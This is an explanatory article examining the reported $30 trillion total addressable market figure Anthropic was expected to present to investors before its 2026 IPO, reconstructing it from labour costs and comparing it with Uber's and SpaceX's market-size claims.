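# Anthropic's $30 trillion market-size claim before its 2026 share sale

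## What was reported in August 2026 and what a total addressable market is

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco and founded in 2021. It develops Claude, a family of language models, which are programs that read and write text and computer code. In the summer of 2026 it was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. On 25 August The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would probably tell prospective investors that its total addressable market exceeded $30 trillion a year. A total addressable market, or TAM, is the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every sale in the market it defines as its own.

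Thirty trillion dollars is close to the annual output of the United States economy. Anthropic's sales at the time were running at about $65 billion a year.

### The terms

If the 10,000 people in a town each spend $200 a year on bread and cakes, a bakery there has a total addressable market (TAM) of $2 million a year. If it sells $150,000 worth a year, it has 7.5% of its market. The TAM is an upper limit on the bakery's sales, not a forecast of them, so it would still be $2 million if the bread were bad, the oven held only forty loaves, or a supermarket opened across the road.

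The TAM depends on how the owner defines the market. Suppose the owner decides that the shop competes for everything the townspeople eat, and that they spend $3,000 each on food. The TAM rises from $2 million to $30 million, even though the bakery's sales haven't changed. A more cautious owner might count only the nearby streets and the goods the shop already bakes, and arrive at about $500,000. This is the serviceable market, the part of a TAM that a company could reach with its present products and locations.

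Companies that go public estimate a total addressable market (TAM) to show investors how much room they have to grow. Bankers build the estimate from industry data and their own models, as Dina (2026) explains in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*.

Revenue is the money a company takes in from sales over a period, before subtracting costs. Fast-growing companies often quote run-rate revenue instead, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic calculates its run-rate in two parts, according to an unnamed person whom Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews cited and the blogger Willison (2026) quoted. It multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12, then adds the results. For example, $4 billion of usage-based sales and $1 billion of subscriptions would give a run-rate of $52 billion plus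 $12 billion, or $64 billion.

When a company is growing this fast, its run-rate is far above what it has taken in over the past year. Anthropic reported a run-rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and above $30 billion by early April 2026, according to announcements collected by Willison (2026). In May it reported $47 billion, but it had taken in far less than that over the previous twelve months.

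A valuation is the price of the whole company, calculated as the share price times the number of shares. It is easy to confuse with the money a company raises. If the bakery has 1,000 shares and a neighbour buys 50 of them at $400 each, the valuation is $400,000, though the neighbour has paid only $20,000.

Before an IPO, a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, a registration statement called an S-1, which contains the prospectus. The company may first submit a confidential draft so that SEC staff can comment on it before investors see it. Anthropic did this, so in August 2026 the public had no S-1 to check a claim about its market against.

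### The IPO plan in August 2026

On 28 May 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. It had not yet set a price or a number of shares, and it did not promise an IPO. The filing gave it "the option to go public" after the SEC finished its review, depending on market conditions and other factors.

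Almost all the more specific details came from anonymous sources. In *Anthropic could raise $100bn, ten times Europe's largest listing in decades*, Stanciuc (2026) summarised the rumours on 22 August: a raise of around $100 billion, a listing as early as October, and backers whose models valued the company at $2 trillion or more, in some cases $3 trillion. At a $2 trillion valuation, raising $100 billion would mean selling about 5% of the company.

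Anthropic itself may not have been aiming for a $2 trillion valuation, although much of the coverage suggested it was. The Financial Times, which Stanciuc cites, reported that senior executives had set no valuation target even privately. A Bloomberg story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) is consistent with this, reporting that the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, had led investor briefings that avoided the subject. Three days later, the Journal described about $2 trillion as the company's target. The safest reading is that the figure originated with investors.

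Bloomberg's sources thought the public filing might come by the end of August but warned that details could change. The S-1 did not become public until 26 October, when Dotson (2026) covered it in *Anthropic files S-1 paperwork for blockbuster AI IPO*.

Fortune (2026) calculated on 14 August that, at a price of $2 trillion, Anthropic would need annual profits of roughly $59 billion to $79 billion to trade at the same multiple of earnings as the average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology firms. Anthropic was then expecting its first operating profit, for a quarter with $10.9 billion of revenue. Investors could also compare it with listed companies, and a Reuters report carried by Euronext named Cloudflare, Palantir and SpaceX among the candidates. Palantir's shares traded at 53 times its expected revenue for the year. Investors who pay such a multiple are paying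 for future growth, and a TAM is a claim about how much room there is for that growth.

### What the Journal reported

Corrie Driebusch's story in the Journal cited people familiar with the matter. They said the TAM was more than $30 trillion, above the $28.5 trillion that the rocket and AI company SpaceX had claimed before its own IPO. They said the figure came from looking at the full scope of work that AI models could complete. Dina reads this as counting human labour instead of software spending, which would explain why the number is so large.

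The rest of the reporting described what was expected. The Standard's *Anthropic expected to tell investors it sees over US$30 trillion*, a Hong Kong reprint of Reuters's summary, keeps the qualification that Anthropic was "likely to tell" investors this. 鲍's *Anthropic拟向投资者披露超30万亿美元市场潜力，IPO估值目标约2万亿美元*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that the plans were still under discussion and that the numbers might change.

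Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied the figure. It did not immediately respond to Reuters, and it did not reply to PYMNTS, the payments-industry news site that published *Anthropic Readies Over $30 Trillion Revenue Forecast for Investors*. Its silence is weak evidence for or against the figure, because US securities law limits what a company may say publicly about a share sale it is preparing.

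The Journal's story is decent evidence that people close to the IPO were working with a figure above $30 trillion in late August, but much weaker evidence of what the final prospectus would contain. The story also left the figure nearly impossible to check. "Work that AI models could complete" might mean work that the models of 2026 could already do or work that later ones might do. It might cover office work or all work, in the United States or worldwide, valued at current wages or at the lower prices an AI company would charge. Each choice could change the total by trillions of dollars.

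Neither the Reuters summary nor Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, breaks down the $30 trillion by industry or country. Nolan names legal work, accounting, engineering and business process outsourcing as examples of the labour such a TAM could include, but gives no sums for them. A table dividing the $30 trillion among sectors would therefore need a source other than these two reports.

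### How the wording changed

Other outlets retold the story within hours, and several dropped the Journal's "likely". Nolan wrote on 26 August that Anthropic "is preparing to tell investors" about its TAM. On 27 August, Chang (2026) wrote in *Anthropic prepares IPO pitch centered on a $30 trillion AI market*, in the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes, that the company "plans to tell investors". *Anthropic to Tell Investors It Has Potential Revenue*, on the technology site Gizmodo, says the company "is intending to tell" them. Dina's article in The Next Web keeps "likely" in its opening sentence, but its title uses "says more", as if Anthropic had already made the claim. Neither Nolan nor Gizmodo cites any source for the claim except the Journal, so the added certainty came from the rewriting.

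Some coverage made a worse change by presenting the market size as a revenue forecast. The Journal's story used the phrase "potential revenue", which a hurried reader can easily take for revenue the company thinks it may earn. PYMNTS went further and put "Revenue Forecast" in its headline. ПРАЙМ's *WSJ* (2026), published the same evening by the Moscow news agency known in English as Prime, had a headline that translates as "Anthropic is preparing a forecast of annual revenue of 30 trillion dollars".

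Anthropic was not preparing such a forecast. Both outlets correctly define a TAM a few lines further down, and Prime's translation of the Journal's sentence keeps the word "likely", so anyone who read to the end could tell that the headline was wrong. Prime also made the Journal's warning stronger. PYMNTS quotes the Journal as saying that TAM figures have historically involved "a bit of guesswork", while Prime's Russian version says they have always involved a large share of it.

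Reuters reported earlier in August, and again in the story that The Standard ran, that Anthropic was projecting revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. This is a forecast of what the company expects to sell in a particular year, so it can be checked against actual revenue. The TAM is at least 150 times larger, has no date by which Anthropic should reach it, and would not be refuted if the company never came near it.

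### What reporters compared it with

Gizmodo's full headline ends with the words "Basically the Entire US GDP", and the article gives US gross domestic product as $32.4 trillion, citing the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Nolan quotes the newsletter editor Fred Hickey, who puts it at $32.5 trillion. Nolan adds that $30 trillion is more than China's GDP and about a quarter of the world's, which is around $120 trillion.

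This comparison gives a sense of scale, but revenue and GDP measure different things. GDP is the value added by all production in a country in a year, so it leaves out what firms buy from one another. If a mill sells a bakery $50,000 of flour and the bakery sells $150,000 of bread, the two businesses have $200,000 of combined revenue, but GDP rises by only $150,000. The combined revenue of American companies is therefore well above American GDP. Gizmodo conflates the two when it jokes that Anthropic is modest enough not to expect to overtake the "revenue" of the richest country in history. Reuters, Gizmodo and Nolan also do not say that the $30 trillion market is only in the United States. If Anthropic meant the whole world, it is fairer to compare the figure with world GDP, of which it is about a quarter.

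Gizmodo's mocking article correctly explains that Anthropic would need a complete monopoly to collect the $30 trillion. But it also says that Anthropic "believes it could 12x" the revenue of the American technology companies by itself, which a TAM does not imply. The article calculates that Anthropic would hold 0.67% of its market by the time it went public. That percentage is $200 billion, the forecast for 2028, divided by $30 trillion, so it does not apply to an IPO in the autumn of 2026. A better measure of the company's position in August is its run-rate of more than $65 billion at the end of July, which Nolan takes from Bloomberg; Gizmodo still used the $47 billion from May. On the July figure, Anthropic had about 0.2% of the market it was reportedly about to claim.

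Nolan also compares TAMs of this size to roughly 40% of the US stock market, which implies that the stock market is worth about $75 trillion. This is the least helpful of the comparisons because a TAM is a single year's sales, while the stock market's value is what investors would pay today for all the future profits of the companies in it.

The Journal compared the $30 trillion in potential revenue with the actual revenue of the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies. Those companies had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion in the previous year, according to the data firm FactSet, so Anthropic's figure is more than twelve times as large. Dina slightly overstates the comparison by calling the 191 the entire listed American technology sector, since the index omits some listed companies, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter. Most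 of the $30 trillion must therefore be money that customers do not currently pay these companies, and the method the Journal described suggests that it now goes to wages.

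## How to rebuild the $30 trillion figure from the cost of human work

If most of the $30 trillion now goes to wages, it should appear in pay statistics. The August stories gave no calculation, so the arithmetic below reconstructs one way to reach $30 trillion. Anthropic and its bankers may have counted something else.

### Which costs add up to $30 trillion

The narrowest base is spending on software, which is what Anthropic sells. The world spends about $1 trillion a year on it, according to the investor-research site Trefis in *Anthropic At $1 Trillion May Actually Be Cheap* (2026). Trefis thinks this is the wrong base, because a hospital that uses Claude to process insurance claims compares Claude's price with the cost of the people who would otherwise process them, not with the price of other software. Alex Brunicki of the investment firm Backed VC made a similar point to Nolan about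 programming, saying that if Claude replaces all of the work, its market is the labour market for that work.

The next candidate is American labour compensation, meaning all wages, salaries and benefits. It is about half of the income that US production generates, or roughly $16 trillion a year with GDP at $32.5 trillion. (The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the exact total.) *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's own research institute, uses a wider measure. It makes the conventional assumption that labour receives 60% of income, which would be $19.5 trillion. Both totals are well below $30 trillion, even though they include the pay of all US workers, including roofers and bus drivers.

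Language models can't do physical work such as roofing, so this estimate counts only cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues place 62.4% of American workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work). The same percentage of $16 trillion is about $10 trillion. That is probably a little low, because managers and professionals earn more than the average worker, but no reasonable correction would raise it to $30 trillion.

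The calculation therefore has to include other countries. World GDP is about $120 trillion. If workers everywhere receive about half of what they produce, their total compensation is about $60 trillion. This is rough, partly because hundreds of millions of people work for themselves on farms and in small shops, where nobody separates wages from profit. The International Labour Organization tries to correct for this in its published estimates.

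| Base | Approximate yearly total |
|---|---|
| Software, worldwide | $1 trillion |
| Pay in US cognitive occupations | $10 trillion |
| All US labour compensation | $16 trillion |
| Half of labour compensation worldwide | $30 trillion |
| All US output (GDP) | $32.5 trillion |
| All labour compensation worldwide | $60 trillion |

The simplest way to reach $30 trillion is to take half of the world's $60 trillion in pay. Whether AI could do half of the world's work depends heavily on the date. From records of how people use Claude, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI already affected 14% of US work, measured by pay. For 2030, they consider shares of 20%, 30% and 50%. Applied to the world's pay, the current share gives about $8 trillion, and the 2030 shares give $12 trillion, $18 trillion and $30 trillion.

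The reported figure matches the most extreme of the three assumptions about 2030, extended to the whole world. The match may be a coincidence. It also makes the claim look stronger than it is, because the 50% describes American jobs, and a larger share of work worldwide is manual. "Affected" is also broader than "completed", since it includes tasks on which AI only helps a person. Still, if Anthropic did use labour costs, $30 trillion is hard to reach with the abilities of 2026 models and depends on models that did not yet exist.

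The $30 trillion could also be US GDP. In September 2026 Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that accompanies the working paper, added up every task performed in the United States "by people and by the machines and software they work with" and arrived at over $30 trillion, which is GDP. That would be much too broad as a market for AI, because it includes the return on every factory, truck and apartment building. GDP fits the Journal's description less well than labour costs do, but the August reports don't rule it out.

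### What a comparison with GDP can show

The $30 trillion TAM is an amount of revenue, so it isn't directly comparable to GDP, which leaves out sales from one firm to another. People compared the figure with GDP as soon as it came out, and Vested Finance's *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market* quotes a widely shared post that joked "they're selling a country". The difference between revenue and GDP matters more for Anthropic than for most companies, because more than 80% of its revenue comes from businesses, according to Trefis.

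Suppose a law firm bills households $1 million a year and pays its staff $600,000. It hands half of the staff's work to Claude, which saves $300,000 in wages and costs $30,000. If the firm doesn't change what it charges, GDP stays the same, because households still buy $1 million of legal services. Anthropic gains $30,000 in revenue, the firm gains $270,000 in profit, and the staff lose $300,000 in wages.

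Now suppose that competition forces the firm to pass on the whole saving to households. They pay $730,000 for the same services, and GDP in current dollars falls by $270,000 unless they spend the difference on something else. Anthropic's revenue is still $30,000. GDP can therefore stay constant or shrink with the same sale, so nobody can infer the size of Anthropic's market from the size of the economy.

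Labour compensation is a better test of the $30 trillion figure than US output, because a customer who buys AI to replace paid work has no reason to spend more than the wages it saves. No business has ever had customers who pay it sums comparable to the output of the United States, so readers are right to want a good explanation, but the comparison does not show that a $30 trillion market is impossible.

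### From the cost of work to one company's revenue

In practice the customer will want to spend much less than that. The cost of the work is only the starting point for estimating revenue, and three more numbers have to follow it:

> revenue = cost of the work AI can do × AI's price as a share of the wage × growth in the quantity bought × the company's share of sales

If AI does $30 trillion of work for 10% of what people charge, customers buy as much work as before, and Anthropic gets 20% of the sales, its revenue is $30 trillion × 0.10 × 1 × 0.20, or $600 billion a year. If the lower price leads customers to buy five times as much work, its revenue is $3 trillion a year.

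A TAM is supposed to be the revenue from winning every sale. If AI companies charged 10% of the wage and the quantity of work stayed the same, that revenue would be $3 trillion, not $30 trillion. A TAM equal to the cost of human work therefore assumes either that AI companies charge as much as the people they replace, or that the quantity of work grows enough to make up for the discount.

The formula multiplies its terms together, so doubling any one doubles the revenue. Some terms are more uncertain than others. The table below starts from the $600 billion example and changes one term at a time.

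| Term | Low value | Revenue | High value | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the work AI can do | $8 trillion | $160 billion | $37 trillion | $740 billion |
| AI's price as a share of the wage | 1% | $60 billion | 50% | $3 trillion |
| Quantity, compared with today | 0.4 times | $240 billion | 5 times | $3 trillion |
| Anthropic's share of sales | 5% | $150 billion | 40% | $1.2 trillion |

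The $8 trillion covers work that AI already affected in 2026. The $37 trillion is 62.4% of the world's pay and assumes AI could do every cognitive job. The low quantity represents slow adoption. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, for example, businesses use AI for only 40% of the work it is suited to. The market-share values are illustrative.

Price is the most important of the four terms, because its plausible range changes the result 50-fold. The cost of the work AI could do is the only term the $30 trillion figure describes, and it matters least, changing the result less than fivefold.

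Actual sales narrow the range a little. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 American businesses used AI for about 10% of the work it affected, or 1.4% of all work. If the whole world had done the same, AI would have handled work worth about $840 billion a year in wages. Anthropic's run-rate of $65 billion was about 8% of that, while in the worked example the company collects only 2% of the value of the work (a price of 10% of that value times a market share of 20%).

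On this evidence, the example may set price, market share or both too low. At 8% of $30 trillion, Anthropic's revenue would be well over $2 trillion. But the 8% is uncertain. The researchers deliberately counted AI use conservatively, scoring work that AI assists at one half and rarely used tasks at zero, so AI may have been doing more than $840 billion worth of work. Some of Anthropic's sales also replace nobody's wages, as when people build programs they would never have paid a programmer to write. And a price that customers accept in 2026 may not last until 2030.

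### Falling prices and the quantity of work

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the price in the worked example fell that fast, it would drop from 10% of the wage to less than 1% in a year. With the other terms unchanged, the $600 billion would become $46 billion, less than Anthropic was already taking in.

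People buy more of what gets cheaper, but revenue grows only if the quantity sold rises by a larger factor than the price falls. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which the quantity rises when the price falls by 1%. If it is 1, total spending stays the same. If it is below 1, cheaper AI reduces the industry's total revenue. The next table repeats the example, with $30 trillion of work and a 20% share, for three elasticities.

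| AI's price as a share of the wage | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3 trillion | $4.2 trillion | $6 trillion |
| 10% | $600 billion | $1.9 trillion | $6 trillion |
| 1% | $60 billion | $600 billion | $6 trillion |

The fivefold growth in quantity when the price falls to 10% of its previous level implies an elasticity of about 0.7. Korinek and colleagues assume 0.5, so that "half of every gain is spent on more of the same task," because tasks depend on one another. A builder who gets architectural drawings for a tenth of the old price still has to pay for bricks and bricklayers, so he won't order ten times as many drawings. In Anthropic's own economic model, spending on a task therefore falls relative to spending on everything else as AI makes the task cheaper.

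The 0.5 is an assumption they took from earlier research, and they note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. The right figure probably differs by kind of work. Demand for software seems far from satisfied, whereas a company needs only one set of audited accounts a year, however little they cost. Demand also depends on the customer's full cost. If somebody has to spend an hour checking the AI's output, a 90% discount on the AI is a much smaller discount on the finished work, and the quantity will grow less.

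In 2026, AI prices fell while Anthropic's revenue grew. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports figures from Ramp, a company that tracks what businesses spend on corporate cards and invoices. The average price of a million tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies bill, fell 41%, from about $1.15 in March to $0.68. Anthropic's revenue run-rate more than doubled between early April and the end of July, although new customers and better models probably explain more of that growth than lower prices do.

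Among Ramp's heaviest users, the top 1% of its customers, however, monthly AI spending per employee fell by 9.7%, from $7,976 to $7,205. Ramp warned that the sample was small and that August may be unusual. But its head of economics, Ara Kharazian, told Nolan that the industry was "very deep into an existing price war" that would reduce what the labs could earn from tokens alone.

The 41% fall is also smaller than the fall of about two thirds over five months that Epoch AI's rate implies. Epoch AI holds the quality of the result fixed, while Ramp averages over whatever businesses buy, and a business that moves to a better model pays more per token. AI companies avoid some of the fall in prices by selling work that earlier models could not do, and they have to keep producing more capable models to continue avoiding it.

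Kharazian told Nolan that, apart from coding agents, the AI labs had not built a product that meaningfully raises productivity for most white-collar workers. If he is right, much of the $30 trillion is the cost of work for which nobody had a good product to sell in 2026.

### Rivals and open models

The last term, Anthropic's share of sales, depends on whether customers need Anthropic in particular. Brunicki told Nolan that this share could fall as companies adopt models made for a single industry and built on cheaper open-source systems. A law firm that needs contracts reviewed, for example, does not need a general-purpose model. Specialized models may take sales from Anthropic, and they also limit what it can charge for work they do adequately, so competition lowers two terms of the formula.

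Businesses were already moving towards cheaper models in the summer of 2026. In Ramp's data, the most expensive models from Anthropic and OpenAI made up 45% of the tokens businesses used, down from a peak of 53% in August. Some of Anthropic's customers switched to its own Claude Sonnet, one of the popular cheaper models, so the company kept them but earned less from each token.

Copying could speed the process up. Nolan reports that in September US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of training models on billions of tokens extracted from American ones. If this training works, a rival can offer much of a new model's ability without paying most of its development cost.

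Anthropic's defenders can answer that the share in the formula is a share of spending, not of work. If the most expensive models handled 45% of the tokens and cost five times as much per token as the rest, they would account for about 80% of the spending. A company could lose most of the world's routine work to open models and still collect a large part of the revenue if it kept the tasks where mistakes do serious harm and customers want the best model.

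This is a reasonable argument, and Anthropic's position in 2026 supports it. In Ramp's index, 43.8% of US businesses paid for Anthropic's products and 39.8% paid for OpenAI's, though many paid for both, so these are not shares of sales. But prices are falling so fast that, at Epoch AI's rate, a task that needs an expensive model this year needs only a cheap one next year. It would therefore be a mistake to apply a leader's share of the hardest work to the whole $30 trillion, most of which is ordinary office work.

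### Anthropic's own scenarios for 2030

Anthropic published its economic scenarios in September 2026, two weeks after the Journal's story. They don't mention a total addressable market, but they contain most of the information needed to estimate how much AI-performed work the United States might buy in 2030. The paper gives no probabilities for the scenarios and presents its authors' views, not necessarily the company's.

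Anthropic puts US GDP in 2030 at $34.1 trillion in its modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in its middle, "substantial" scenario, and $44.4 trillion in its extreme one. All three figures are at 2025 prices, so they exclude inflation after that year. If prices rose by 2.5% a year, the middle figure would be about $41 trillion at 2030 prices. The $32.5 trillion that reporters used in August 2026 was at 2026 prices, so subtracting it from any of the three would understate the growth.

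| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP in 2030, at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Share of tasks that AI performs or assists | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Labour income | $20.3 trillion | $20.4 trillion | $20.1 trillion |
| Payments for work AI does by itself | $0.35 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

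The first four rows come from Korinek and colleagues and the accompanying page. Labour income, which is GDP multiplied by labour's share, is about $20 trillion in every scenario, so even in 2030 American pay alone would not add up to a $30 trillion market.

The last row follows from the paper's equations. In the middle scenario, AI performs or assists with 12% of the tasks that people did before, and does three quarters of those, or 9% of the total, without a person. Labour received 60% of national income, so the automated tasks accounted for 5.4%. AI does them for 36% less. With an elasticity of 0.5, the lower price reduces spending on these tasks by about 20%, to 4.3% of income, and a slightly higher cost of capital raises that to 4.4%. With a GDP of $36.3 trillion, this is $1.6 trillion a year.

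That money has to pay every supplier of what replaces the workers, including chips, electricity, data centres and the customer's own equipment. It excludes fees for AI that assists a person, which would raise the total. If Anthropic collected 20% of it, its American revenue from automated work would be about $320 billion. If the rest of the world adopted AI as fast as the United States, the worldwide total for all suppliers would be roughly $6 trillion in the middle scenario and $19 trillion in the extreme one.

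Neither reaches $30 trillion. This is consistent with the reported TAM, which counts work that AI could do, while the scenarios estimate work that it actually does. The shortfall gives a size for the gap between potential and actual use. In the middle scenario, businesses use AI for fewer than half of the tasks it is suited to, and they pay less for the result than they used to pay people. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads the institute, similarly told NPR, as Nolan reports, that the technology would keep improving very fast but would spread "more slowly" than most people assume.

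The scenarios' estimates could be too low because they leave out robots, and Anthropic says that more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The estimates could also be too high, because the model calculates what the economy can produce without accounting for whether people have the income to buy it. In the extreme scenario, nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed and all the growth that AI adds goes to the owners of capital. Some reviewers thought this scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

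The extreme scenario has the economy growing by 15% a year, but the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth within the next decade. According to Nolan, Moll lists five things that would all have to go right. One is that automation spreads far faster than it ever has. Two others concern the quantity term in the formula. People would have to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, and demand would have to be high enough to absorb all the new output. Getting from the world's pay to a $30 trillion market requires assuming a 50% reach for AI by 2030, which appears only in the scenario that Moll and Imas find least believable.

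## How to compare the figure with earlier market-size claims

Reporters compared Anthropic's $30 trillion claim with those of Uber, the ride and delivery company, which went public in May 2019, and SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. A reader using such a precedent should take the number from the company's own filing, work out what it includes, and then see how much revenue followed. Newspaper summaries are a poor substitute for the filing, as Uber's claim shows.

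### Uber in 2019

Nolan and Dina both give Uber's claimed market as $6 trillion, the value of all travel by private car and public transport. That covers only one of Uber's three businesses. In its prospectus, Uber (2019) put personal travel in 175 countries at $5.7 trillion a year, and mentioned another $0.5 trillion in 20 countries where it owned minority stakes in local companies. It also claimed $2.8 trillion for restaurant meals and $3.8 trillion for road freight. Without the $0.5 trillion, the three markets add up to $12.3 trillion, about twice the press figure.

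Uber also estimated a serviceable market for each business.

| Market | TAM | Serviceable market | What the serviceable market leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal travel | $5.7 trillion | $2.5 trillion | Public transport, trips over 30 miles, and countries that Uber had not entered or where regulation held it back |
| Restaurant meals | $2.8 trillion | $0.8 trillion | Meals eaten in the restaurant |
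| Road freight | $3.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion | Everywhere except the United States and Europe |
| Total | $12.3 trillion | $4.6 trillion | |

Even the smaller figures were generous. Uber defined its serviceable market as the one it currently addressed. Its freight business operated only in the United States, where it competed for the $72 billion a year that went through freight brokers, but its $1.3 trillion freight figure also included all other American trucking and $600 billion of European trucking. Uber had announced its expansion into Europe only two months earlier.

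Uber valued travel by multiplying miles by a cost per mile. It priced most car miles at the cost of owning and running a car, which averaged 64 cents across the 175 countries. Its own riders paid about $1.60 a mile in 2018 ($41.5 billion for roughly 26 billion miles). The market Uber claimed therefore consisted mostly of people who could already travel for less than half its price, and it hoped driverless cars and shared rides would eventually lower its fares enough to win them. Anthropic has the opposite problem, because Claude is cheaper than the work it would replace.

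Uber's figure also counted everything customers would pay, though Uber keeps only part of that. In 2018 customers spent $49.8 billion through its apps, and Uber's revenue was $11.3 billion, or 23%. Most of the rest went to drivers, restaurants and truckers. At the same percentage, $12.3 trillion of sales would have produced about $2.8 trillion in revenue. A TAM usually measures potential revenue, so by that definition the claim was more than four times too high, even assuming Uber could win every customer.

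Uber's revenue in 2024 was about $44 billion, according to its annual report. It had almost quadrupled in six years, growing by about 25% a year, but was still less than 0.4% of the claimed $12.3 trillion market. Uber could have grown just as much in a market a tenth of that size, so its growth is not evidence that the figure was right.

### SpaceX in 2026

In the filing it published on 20 May 2026, SpaceX said it had identified "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history" and put it at $28.5 trillion (Fortune, 2026). The amended filing gives the market size and revenue for each part of the business (SpaceX, 2026).

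| Business | Claimed market | Revenue in 2025 | Market divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space (mainly rocket launches) | $0.37 trillion | $4.1 billion | 90 |
| Connectivity (Starlink satellite internet) | $1.6 trillion | $11.4 billion | 140 |
| AI | $26.5 trillion | $3.2 billion | 8,300 |
| Total | $28.5 trillion | $18.7 billion | 1,500 |

The rocket and satellite claims are large but not unusual for a growing company. AI makes up 93% of the total, and Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) interprets the filing as a sign that SpaceX meant to take business from AI companies that investors already favoured. SpaceX had owned its AI business only since February 2026, when it bought xAI, the maker of the Grok models. That business brought in 17% of the company's revenue in 2025 and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

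Within AI, SpaceX attributed $2.4 trillion to infrastructure, $760 billion to consumer subscriptions, $600 billion to digital advertising and $22.7 trillion to "enterprise applications". The enterprise figure is 80% of the $28.5 trillion total and more than twenty times what the world spends on software, so it can't be an estimate of existing software budgets. It is more likely based on the cost of office work. SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla were developing a product named Macrohard, which SpaceX described as able to emulate whole digital workflows. If the figure is based on office work, most of SpaceX's claim is of the same kind as Anthropic's, which came three months later.

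SpaceX's $28.5 trillion estimate left out China and Russia, whereas the August reports don't say which countries Anthropic counted in its $30 trillion. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from the gap about which company was bolder. Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) compared SpaceX's figure with US GDP, as reporters later did with Anthropic's, but added that SpaceX operates in 164 countries and that world GDP is nearly $111 trillion.

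SpaceX told investors "not to give undue weight" to its market data, but they still paid a very high price. The IPO valued the company at $1.77 trillion, according to 金融界's *Anthropic抛出30万亿美元TAM“超级叙事”，携“火箭式增长”冲刺2万亿美元IPO* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. That is 95 times its 2025 revenue. *The $1.8 Trillion Question* (Sathiaseelan, 2026), a Cambridge Judge Business School paper, examines the assumptions that such a price requires. Dina noted that by late August, SpaceX's record market-size estimate had not kept its share price up.

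It is too early to judge SpaceX's claim by the revenue that followed. In the first quarter of 2026, before the IPO, SpaceX took in $4.7 billion, almost exactly its 2025 pace. Its AI revenue was about to rise steeply, but for a reason that had little to do with enterprise applications. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, with lower payments at first. Either side may end the agreements on 90 days' notice after the first three months. The full rate comes to $15 billion a year, nearly five times what SpaceX's AI business earned in 2025. Any check of SpaceX's claim in 2027 should first subtract this money, because it depends on Claude's success rather than Grok's and belongs to the $2.4 trillion infrastructure market.

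### The three claims side by side

| Company | Claimed market | Revenue at the time | Market divided by revenue | Revenue since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, May 2019 | $12.3 trillion | $11.3 billion (2018) | 1,100 | $44 billion (2024) |
| SpaceX, May 2026 | $28.5 trillion | $18.7 billion (2025) | 1,500 | No full year yet |
| Anthropic, August 2026 (as reported) | $30 trillion | $65 billion (run-rate, July) | 460 | No full year yet |

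Anthropic's claim looks the most modest of the three only because the table compares its run-rate with the other companies' full-year revenue. Anthropic's run-rate reached $9 billion only at the end of 2025, so its revenue for that year was lower. Using 2025 revenue, the ratio is above 3,300, the highest in the table. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to 金融界, and four such quarters would give a ratio of about 650.

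The ratios are all correct, and they differ so much because Anthropic was growing far faster than the other two companies. Its revenue in that quarter was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while Uber's revenue grew by 42% in the year before its IPO. A high ratio shows how much of the argument for the shares depends on sales the company has not yet made. It doesn't prove exaggeration, since any young company in a large market has a high ratio.

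### The big market delusion

The best-known criticism of arguments from market size is *The Big Market Delusion* (Cornell and Damodaran, 2020), an article in the Financial Analysts Journal. It argues that a large new market leads investors to overprice the companies in it as a group, even if the market turns out to be as large as everyone hoped.

Suppose a new market will be worth $100 billion a year in ten years, and ten companies are competing for it. Investors in each company expect it to win 30% of sales. Each expectation could be reasonable, and one or two may come true. But the ten share prices are together based on $300 billion of revenue in a $100 billion market, so most investors must be disappointed.

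Investors don't notice the contradiction because nobody has to add up the expectations. In his summary, *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion*, Damodaran (2019) blames overconfidence and the way investors set prices. Founders and venture capitalists are more confident than most people, or they would have chosen other work, and big markets attract the most confident of them. Investors price a young company by comparing its users or sales with those of similar companies, without writing down the revenue the price requires. He adds that companies have come to justify such prices with TAMs based on "nonsensical notions of what accessible means".

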